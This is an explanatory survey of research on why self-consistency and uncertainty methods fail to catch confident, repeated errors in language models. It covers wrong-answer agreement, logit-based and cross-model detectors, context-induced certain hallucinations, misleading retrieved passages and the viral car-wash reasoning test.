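$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

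where $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If six samples are wrong and split four to two, $C$ is $(12 + 2)/30 = 0.47$.

Reasoning raised the chance of repeating the same wrong answer in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both model sizes. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. A model that reasons gets more problems right, so its remaining errors come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors with reasoning and at least two without, and the increase was nearly as large.

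The practical effect was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also reduced the number of errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement remained a strong signal of correctness, though slightly weaker. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of agreement fell with reasoning from 0.952 to 0.918 on the 500 mathematics problems and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks.

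In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why wrong answers agree, using Ding's GPT-4.1 data and five open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 series. They estimated how often a model prefers each wrong answer to a question, then simulated independent draws with those preferences. For the open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement among wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with no answer options. The GPT-4.1 and open-model data came from different procedures, so the difference in results may not be due to the models.

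If a stable preference explains the agreement, drawing more samples won't expose the error, because they all come from the same distribution. A hundred samples only measure the model's preference for the wrong answer more precisely than ten do. None of these newer studies counts self-consistent errors by the strict definition, so it is unknown whether the number of such errors also holds steady in the largest models of 2026.

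### Using logits instead of probabilities

Ma and colleagues propose a way to get some information out of unanimous samples. Before a model computes token probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token's probability depends only on the differences between logits. With two possible tokens, logits of 20 and 10 give the first token a probability of 0.99995, and so do logits of 12 and 2. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall size of the logits, which this calculation discards, is useful because logits tend to be higher on material that the model has had ample training on.

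Their method, Semantic Energy, samples answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then scores a group $C$ by its negative logits:

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C}\frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} -z_t$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $T_s$ is the number of tokens in answer $s$ and $z_t$ is the logit of the token chosen at step $t$. If all the answers to one question agree with an average logit of 20, the score is −20. If all the answers to another agree with an average of 12, the score is −12, so the method ranks the second question as more uncertain. Semantic entropy is zero for both.

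On two models and two datasets, Semantic Energy raised the overall AUROC by between 0.03 and 0.06. On questions where all the samples agreed, semantic entropy was always zero, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. Semantic Energy scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on these questions, which is better than chance, but it still ranked a correct answer as more suspect than a wrong one 33% to 41% of the time.

The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't fix the level of the logits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like a measure of confidence only as a side effect of how developers initialise and regularise a network. Their rationale also implies a limit that better training wouldn't remove. If logits are high for material that appears often in training, they should also be high for a falsehood repeated often in the training text, and Semantic Energy would then rate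 the falsehood as safe.

The method also needs access to logits, which commercial models generally don't expose. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested a substitute score based on token probabilities and how much they vary between samples. When all the answers formed one group, this score was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median correct answer.

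### Bringing in a second model

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A second model might therefore contain evidence of the error that is missing from the first.

Their cross-model probe passes the question and the first model's answer through a second model, the verifier, without asking it to write anything. One probe reads the first model's activations and gives an error score $s_M$. Another reads the verifier's activations and gives $s_V$. The final score is

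$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

with $\lambda$ chosen between 0 and 1 on separate validation data. On self-consistent errors, the combined score raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they didn't. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, it rose from 0.79 to 0.87 in the first case and from 0.73 to 0.83 in the second. Performance on inconsistent errors improved in nearly every case too, so a gap remained.

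The choice of verifier shows where the gains come from. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Combined | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With Qwen2.5 72B, $\lambda$ is 1, so the first model's activations contribute nothing. Most of the gain from a large verifier seems to come from its greater capability. The results with the small Llama model are better evidence that a different perspective helps, because its probe was slightly worse than the original but improved the result when the two were combined.

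The 9.6% figure also needs care because Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5 14B and presumably knew many of the answers, which lowers the overlap. Ding found much more overlap among questions that two models both got wrong, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing the same wrong option on 10 of 14. Each question had only three wrong options, so some matches would occur by chance, but 10 is more than chance would explain.

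A cross-model check can also work from text alone. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the average similarity among a model's own answers with the average similarity between its answers and those of other models:

$$EU = \text{similarity to itself} - \text{similarity to other models}$$

Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, while three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney". If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones have 0, the model's average similarity to the others is 0.25, and the score is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. If all four other models also answer "Sydney", the score is zero and the error goes undetected.

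Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the 5% of cases where a model's samples agreed most, this score was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Ten samples also gave better results overall when split evenly across the five models than when they all came from one. The method worked best on questions with a single correct answer, and it can raise the same false alarm as entropy when there are several.

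### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues argue in *Position*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that the mainstream methods are all forms of unsupervised clustering. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabeled data into groups by similarity. It can measure how tight the groups are but not whether they correspond to anything real. They argue that uncertainty scores likewise measure only how stable a model's answers are, so the scores are "fundamentally blind to factual reality".

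The description fits semantic entropy well, since grouping answers is one of its steps. It also fits methods that link similar answers in a graph and estimate the number of groups. It is less convincing for P(True), which scores a single answer. Chen and colleagues' evidence is a plot in which the model's internal states for high and low P(True) scores occupy separate regions, which doesn't show that the score is unrelated to truth. In Tan and colleagues' tests, P(True) scored between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy. The critique does not cover token-level entropy, ensembles of separately trained models or probes trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect.

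Chen and colleagues also show that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain with the 10% that P(True) ranked as most uncertain. Based on the overlap they report, only about 15% of the questions on one list were also on the other.

One objection is that an uncertainty score should measure what a model believes, so high confidence in a false belief is the model's failure, not the score's. Chen and colleagues accept that such a score is useful for research, but reply that it isn't a safeguard and that researchers already judge these methods by whether they predict correct answers. Another objection is that larger models will be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence will match their accuracy. Chen and colleagues respond that training on human preferences can undo this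 by rewarding an authoritative tone. Self-consistent errors don't decline with model size, which supports their doubts but doesn't identify the cause.

Chen and colleagues answer the most important objection, that agreement predicts correctness well enough in practice, by arguing that easy cases dominate the average. The mixture calculation illustrates this problem. They recommend setting a detector to flag very few correct answers, for example fewer than 0.1%, and counting how many errors it still catches. Discrete semantic entropy always gives unanimous errors a score of zero, so any threshold above zero misses all of them, and a threshold that flags a score of zero flags every answer.

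But a method can miss every unanimous error and still provide evidence. Suppose a model's samples are unanimous on 80% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If it is right 90% of the time overall, a unanimous answer is correct with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4} \approx 0.95$$

The same calculation gives 0.67 if the model is right only half the time and 0.33 if it is right 20% of the time. Similarly, in the theorem by Tomov and colleagues, low entropy is reassuring only when the model's average loss is low. Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification", and in their analysis it predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85. Agreement therefore gives some information about correctness, but how far a user should trust a unanimous answer depends on how often the model is right about that kind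 of question, which the user can't learn from the samples.

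## Can context make a model confidently wrong about something it knows?

A model that repeats a wrong answer in every sample may never have learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked whether harmless text around a question can also make a model answer wrongly with high certainty when it otherwise answers correctly every time. They call such errors CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". Teaching the model more facts wouldn't prevent them, and an uncertainty-based detector would miss them.

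### The experiment

The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The main models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction tuning.

1. Establish what the model knows. After seeing three example questions with answers, the model answered the test question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The question counted as known if all six answers matched the reference answer exactly.
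2. Add a framing. In one version, a child asks for help with "a big school project". In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a hard test. Alice is the smarter one, Bob only needs half marks to pass, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Only one example question followed the framing.
3. Keep the known questions that the model now got wrong. A set of rules then discarded synonyms, near matches and non-answers, which removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors.
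4. Measure the certainty of each wrong answer in three ways: the probability of its first token, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy over ten samples at a temperature of 1.

To decide what counts as certain, Simhi and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big( N_{\text{wrong}}(t) + N_{\text{right}}(t) \big)$$

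Here $N_{\text{wrong}}(t)$ is the number of wrong answers with certainty above $t$, and $N_{\text{right}}(t)$ is the number of correct answers with certainty below $t$.

They used equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, which makes the test stricter. With the child framing, Mistral gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 correct ones on TriviaQA. Suppose a lower threshold would label another 5% of the correct answers certain, but also half of the wrong ones. With the natural proportions, that adds 946 correct answers and 346 wrong ones, so the formula would choose the lower threshold despite the extra errors. With equal numbers, the same change would add ten wrong answers for every correct one, so the formula would reject it.

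### How many errors were certain?

Between 10% and 40% of the errors had a certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, the framing and the measure of certainty. For Mistral with the child framing, the threshold on first-token probability was 0.5, and about 20% of the errors were above it. That is a substantial share of the errors, but only about 140 of the roughly 19,600 questions the model knew the answer to, or 0.7%.

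The threshold for calling an error "certain" also depends on the model. Simhi and colleagues give one example of a certain error for each model. The first-token probabilities in these examples are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49 for the three base models, which few people would call certain, and 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99 for the instruction-tuned models.

Instruction tuning made errors look more confident. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, whereas about 20% of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A larger model did no better, as the errors of Gemma 2 27B were about as certain as those of the 9B model, and sometimes slightly more so.

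No certainty score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so some errors will land above any threshold by chance. To test whether chance alone explained these errors, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced high-certainty errors under both framings. They divided the number of questions that did so under both framings by the number that did so under at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap was 27.4%, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen errors.

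Comparing with the random figure overstates the contrast. The same number of Llama's *least* certain errors overlapped by 17.9%. Some questions evidently lead the model to err under either framing, whether or not it is confident, and certainty adds about ten percentage points to the overlap. The difference was larger for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, at 36.5% compared with 14.4%.

### Were the framings really harmless?

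In the published version of the paper, Simhi and colleagues describe the trigger as "a seemingly trivial perturbation". That description fits the child's request better than the Alice and Bob text, which casts the model as the weaker student and tells it that half marks are enough. A wrong answer could be a reasonable way to play that role.

*HACK*, a follow-up that Simhi and a larger team released in October 2025, tested more framings on the three base models. Some prompts demand accuracy, some adopt a persona, and others imitate ordinary requests for help, which human annotators rated as neutral. The table gives the share of known questions that the models then got wrong, from the lowest model to the highest.

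| Framing | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Demand for accuracy | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

Neutral prompts produced nearly as many errors as the Alice and Bob text, so realism is not the main problem. Llama normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate."

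The rows are similar even though some prompts demand accuracy and others permit the model to do badly, so the cause may be something that all the prompts share. Every framed prompt had one example question, while the test of knowledge had three, so some of the errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the framing. Comparing the framed prompts with a plain prompt that also has one example would settle this.

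*HACK* sorts hallucinations into four groups by whether the model knows the answer and how certain it is.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | Certainty misalignment (the CHOKE case) | Hesitation |
| Doesn't know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Using 56 ordinary requests, the researchers found that 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions had high certainty. These figures complicate the claim about instruction tuning. For Mistral on Natural Questions, tuning raised the share from 20.0% to 31.2% when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, but lowered it from 39.6% to 28.7% when it was measured by first-token probability. Each model has its own threshold for high certainty, so a tuned model can be more confident in its errors without having a larger share of them above its threshold.

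Different models rarely failed on the same questions. Among questions that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, which is encouraging for methods that compare models.

The team also measured how many of the confident errors various remedies catch. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but poorly on these, which is almost inevitable because the group is defined by certainty. Prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer did worst of all, although the definition did not make that inevitable. A probe trained with extra examples of confident errors did best, but it beat existing methods by only 1 to 5 points.

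### Did the models know the answers?

Six correct answers out of six is a weaker test than it appears, because a low temperature favours the likelier answer. A model that gives the right one-token answer 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 would get all five samples right 74% of the time at 0.5. A question can therefore count as known even if the model would get it wrong one time in five at a temperature of 1.

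*HACK* offers some evidence that the test identifies what the model knows. The experiment used steering, which shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with correct answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer in some form. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. This difference supports separating the two kinds of error, although most of the errors on known questions remained.

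Passing a stricter test of repetition doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3 30B answered correctly in all 30 samples and added interfering text, such as a conversation in which other agents agree on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Because the added text supports a falsehood, it is much stronger interference than a child's request for help, but the result shows that perfect consistency in one context is weak evidence of how a model will answer in another.

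Xu and colleagues suggest also testing related facts. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If a model always answers the main question correctly, but answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 50% and 20% of the time, its score is $(1 \times 1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2)^{1/4} = 0.56$. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest.

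Another approach is to look for the right answer among the model's token probabilities. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) counted errors where the possible first tokens of the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. These made up 16% of errors for the smallest instruction-tuned models and 47% for Llama 3.1 70B. But in about four-fifths of these cases, the model began with a correct token and then continued incorrectly, for example by answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model knows the answer is Adam Smith. Without those cases, the share ranges from 3% to 10%.

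These tests disagree because each describes what a model does under particular conditions. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) defines "factual accessibility" as producing an accepted answer under a specific set of conditions, namely the question, conversation history, serving set-up and grading rule. By that definition, CHOKE shows that a fact was accessible with one prompt but not with another, which is a weaker claim than saying the model knew the answer and overrode it.

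The grading rule also counts some defensible answers as hallucinations. One of the six published examples asks for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The reference answer is "biodiversity", and the answer graded as a hallucination is "species richness", which is arguably better. Another asks who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. June Lockhart did in the 1960s series and Molly Parker did in the 2018 remake, so the answer graded as an error is valid, because the question doesn't specify the version.

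*HACK* reports a manual check of 40 answers labelled as errors, only one of which was actually correct. But correct answers are likely to be confident, so the mislabelled ones could be concentrated among the confident errors, the group that matters here. If 2.5% of all answers labelled as errors are correct, all of those correct answers are confident, and a fifth of all answers labelled as errors are confident, then 12.5% of the supposed confident errors are correct.

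### When the context contains a falsehood

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. A retrieved passage is a much better reason for a model to change its answer than a neutral framing is. If the passage is wrong, the sampled answers may all repeat the error.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to contain plausible falsehoods. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, the true passage or the false one. The share of correct answers varied widely from question to question with no passage, but was close to zero for most questions with the false one. On questions that the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage, an uncertainty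 score based on logits generally became lower and less varied as the answers became wrong.

All 15 samples could be wrong in different ways, so a share of zero doesn't prove that the wrong answers agree. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured agreement directly. The table shows their results for Llama 2 Chat 7B on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, before and after adding documents found by keyword search. The last column gives semantic entropy, a graded count of the distinct meanings among ten samples. Their version doesn't rescale the group probabilities to sum to 1, so it can exceed 2.30.

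| Effect of retrieval on the answer | Semantic entropy | Distinct meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stayed the same | 3.78 → 3.21 | 1.95 → 1.17 |
| Wrong, stayed the same | 4.16 → 3.55 | 2.45 → 1.34 |
| Wrong, became right | 4.89 → 3.02 | 4.13 → 1.14 |
| Right, became wrong | 4.15 → 3.55 | 2.59 → 1.45 |

Wrong answers became more uniform. In the last row, the new wrong answers varied less than the correct answers they replaced. On these averages, a detector that flags anything with more than two meanings would have flagged the correct answers and passed the wrong ones. Wrong answers after retrieval still varied slightly more than right ones, so some signal remains.

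Even irrelevant documents reduced the variation, although they did not improve accuracy. The count fell from 4.25 to 2.28 for Llama 2 and from 4.18 to 1.08 for Mistral 7B. But on questions where Llama 2 kept its original answer, semantic entropy rose from 3.90 to 4.32, so the overall fall must come from questions where the answer changed. On some of those, the model may have replied that the document doesn't contain the information. Such replies would be uniform and sensible but would count as wrong.

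Other studies of irrelevant text have produced conflicting results. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to ten retrieved ones and found that accuracy and certainty fell for most systems on two of three tasks. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also found that confidence became more diffuse when none of the passages helped. In *NOVA* (2026), by contrast, irrelevant passages raised models' stated confidence, while contradictory ones left it about the same. The evidence on false text is more consistent. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 expressed wrong answers more confidently as the share of misleading text grew.

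The effect can be small when the misleading passages come from an ordinary search. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of 5,008 questions ten times, each time with a different retrieved passage. First-token entropy averaged 1.22 nats for misleading passages and 1.33 for the others. Choosing the passage with the lowest entropy selected a misleading one 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a random choice, and was worse than random on only three of the five datasets.

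Yet the same rule improved the answers. Their average overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51, compared with 0.33 for a random passage. Low entropy seems to rule out passages that contain no answer, but it doesn't show whether an answer is true.

Soudani and colleagues propose lowering the uncertainty score when the retrieved text supports the answer and raising it when the text contradicts it. Their best version raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on PopQA from 0.64 to 0.72. But the correction assumes that the retrieved text is accurate, so it would lower the uncertainty score of an answer copied from a false passage.

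## Why do consistency checks miss errors of physical common sense?

A model can repeat a wrong answer even when nothing in the prompt is false or unusual. In an example that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks a chatbot whether to walk or drive. They need to drive because the car has to be at the car wash, but many chatbots recommended walking.

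In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, with no other instructions. On the first attempt, 11 chose correctly. Wunderlich then asked every model the question ten more times. Five were right all ten times, 33 were wrong all ten times, and the other 15 gave both answers.

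### The entropy of ten answers

These counts are enough to calculate a discrete semantic entropy for each model. The answers have only two meanings, "drive" and "walk", so the entropy is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. GPT-5 chose "drive" seven times and "walk" three times, so its entropy is $-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.3 = 0.61$. Wunderlich didn't run a detector, so the entropies in the table are calculated from the counts.

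| Right answers out of ten | Models | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0 |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 0.50 |
| 7 | GPT-5 | 0.61 |
| 6 | GLM-4.7 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 Flash, Sonar Pro | 0.67 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro EU, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.50 |
| 1 | DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 0.33 |
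| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model | 0 |

A detector with a threshold of 0.4 nats would flag GPT-5 and pass GPT-5.2, which was wrong every time. It would also pass the four models that were wrong nine times out of ten and flag the two that were right eight times out of ten.

If each model's more frequent answer counts as its final one, nine models are right and 43 are wrong, excluding Kimi K2.5, which was tied. Entropy separates the right models from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance. This figure doesn't measure how detectors perform in general, because it compares many models on one question that became famous because models fail it. But on this question, agreement was usually misleading, since only five of the 38 models whose ten answers all matched were right.

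A model that gives the same answer ten times in a row may still give a different one on another attempt. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on its first attempt, then incorrectly on the next ten.

Comparing the models' reasons would have added little, because nearly all the wrong answers cited the short distance and the fuel saved by walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still chose "walk". Some right answers had worse reasons than the wrong ones. Sonar answered correctly only once, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

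### Why the models prefer walking

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the preference directly in seven open models. They added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

$$s = \ln p(\text{walk}) - \ln p(\text{drive})$$

This score, called the log-odds, is positive when the model favours walking. If walking and driving are the only options, a score of $s$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$ for "walk". Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the car-wash question, which here used a distance of 100 metres. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, corresponding to probabilities from about 0.90 to 0.999999.

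At a score of 2.2, ten independent draws would all be "walk" about 35% of the time, so a detector would usually find some variation. At 4.7, they would all be "walk" 91% of the time. Four of the six models had average scores of 4.7 or higher.

Li and colleagues also tried two similar errands, buying petrol 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, the six models favoured driving on only 9 of 108 prompts. The tyre question is debatable because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and the paper elsewhere gives this as an example of an action whose preconditions aren't met. Without that question, the count is 3 out of 72.

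To find out where the preference for walking comes from, the researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. A short distance is a good reason to walk to a coffee shop, but it is irrelevant to the car wash because the car has to be there. A model that accounted for this should give the car wash much the same score at any distance. Instead, in all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in a similar way for both errands, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97.

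The purpose of the trip did have an effect, but it worked like a fixed discount:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. At 10 metres, Qwen3.5 27B had a score of 6.1 for coffee and 2.4 for the car wash. It was less inclined to walk to the car wash, but not by enough to change its answer. Of the distances tested, 1 km was the first at which it favoured driving to the car wash, compared with 3 km for coffee.

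Entropy is a poor guide here because the wrong answer becomes more consistent as the misleading cue gets stronger. Entropy is highest when the score is near zero, which for Qwen3.5 27B happens a little short of 1 km, just before the model switches to the right answer. At 10 metres, the model gives the wrong answer, "walk", a probability of 0.92, so its samples vary less.

When Li and colleagues replaced the distance with a blank, every model's answer moved towards driving, which suggests the same cause. Hiding the goal of the trip generally had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. The size of the difference between the two effects depended heavily on the replacement text, so the distance curves are better evidence.

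The seventh model, GPT-OSS 120B, favoured driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away (log-odds of 0.9), so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. But in Wunderlich's test, it chose "drive" only once in ten runs. That test used a different wording and distance, and it also had models write out a reason, whereas the log-odds measure the choice before the model has written anything. The scores therefore describe the models' initial preferences well, but not always their final answers.

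### The opposite error

If a model can answer "drive" merely because it has a weak preference for walking, the right answer alone doesn't show that it took the car into account. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices in two versions that differ by a small edit. Changing a couch to a lamp, for example, removes the need for a vehicle. Human raters had to agree that the edit reversed the sensible choice. The main score, selectivity, is

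$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the more demanding option when the hidden constraint applies and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the constraint is absent. A model that always chose to drive would score zero.

All ten models tested were more likely to apply a nonexistent constraint than to miss a real one. They applied nonexistent constraints in 12% to 39% of samples, compared with 10% for the human raters. The human figure probably understates human error, because the same ratings determined which scenarios went into the test.

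CORE-100 also shows how often such errors repeat, because each model answered all 400 prompts, including versions with an extra clause, seven times. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.6 was right all seven times on 380 prompts and gave only about four right answers in the 140 samples for the other 20. Even if those four came from different prompts, the remaining 16 prompts must each have produced seven identical wrong answers, and so an entropy of zero. Nearly all of Opus's errors came from applying a constraint that was absent. A consistency-based detector would miss most of these errors, just as it misses the car-wash error in other models.

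### Do the models lack the knowledge?

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the underlying failure salience bias, meaning that prominent details, especially numbers, lead a model to start calculating before it has checked whether the plan can work. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon, each presented with figures that encourage the model to plan. The right response is to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models scored below 30%. Success rates fell as requests included more irrelevant figures.

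These rates aren't estimates of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote requests to hide the problem better and kept those that a strong model failed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. They took responses in which four models mentioned the problem but went along with the request anyway, then asked the models about the same situations in other ways. When the new prompt named the problem, or asked about the underlying fact on its own, all four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This is less surprising given that the models had already mentioned the problem. The experiment doesn't cover responses that never mentioned it, where the models may have lacked the knowledge.

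GLM-5.1 complied in about 56% of the cases in which it recognised a problem. The paper reports 86.2% because it leaves out the cases in which the model recognised the problem and refused.

Changing the prompt without adding facts gives better evidence that the knowledge is present. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. One told the model to write out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, a job-interview format known as STAR. Another included a user profile stating that the car was parked in the driveway.

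| Instructions | Right answers out of 20 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Role as an expert adviser | 0 | 0 |
| Role and user profile | 6 | 0.61 |
| Role and STAR | 17 | 0.42 |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 19 | 0.20 |

The entropies are again calculated from the counts. Adding the profile made the model more accurate but also raised its score from zero to 0.61, which made it look less reliable.

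With STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, but focused on the person in the three failures. Jo argues that writing down the goal first puts the constraint in the text the model uses to generate its answer.

The benefit disappeared when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. Jo then put STAR inside the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which had more than 60 lines and included instructions such as "Lead with specifics". The model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times with another. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there.

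Jo blames the instructions that put the conclusion before the reasoning. That example fits the explanation, but the long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and added many other rules, and Jo didn't remove them one at a time. The study also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without instructions, so some of the perfect score may be due to the newer model rather than STAR.

Li and colleagues found that a prompt can also introduce a new error instead of removing the original one. They tried three general prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the necessary conditions or break down the goal. Only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, and the gain was small (0.04). In a fourth prompt, they asked the models to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable, and DeepSeek R1 became 31 percentage points more likely to apply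 a constraint that wasn't there. A test containing only questions like the car-wash one would have missed this, because the model's accuracy on those barely changed.

### Is the question unfair?

One objection is that the car-wash question is underspecified, because the car might already be at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some social media users blamed the testers for leaving out information. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash, which fits this reading.

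Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback, gave 10,000 people the same forced choice, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models were right more often. Some of the other 28.5% of people may have assumed that the car was already there, and others may have answered too quickly.

Ambiguity may explain some answers to the original question, but it can't explain the errors models make when the missing fact is supplied or when people agree on the right choice. When Jo's user profile said where the car was, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking 14 times out of 20. CORE-100 required at least four of five human raters to agree on the right choice for each version of a scenario. One scenario asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

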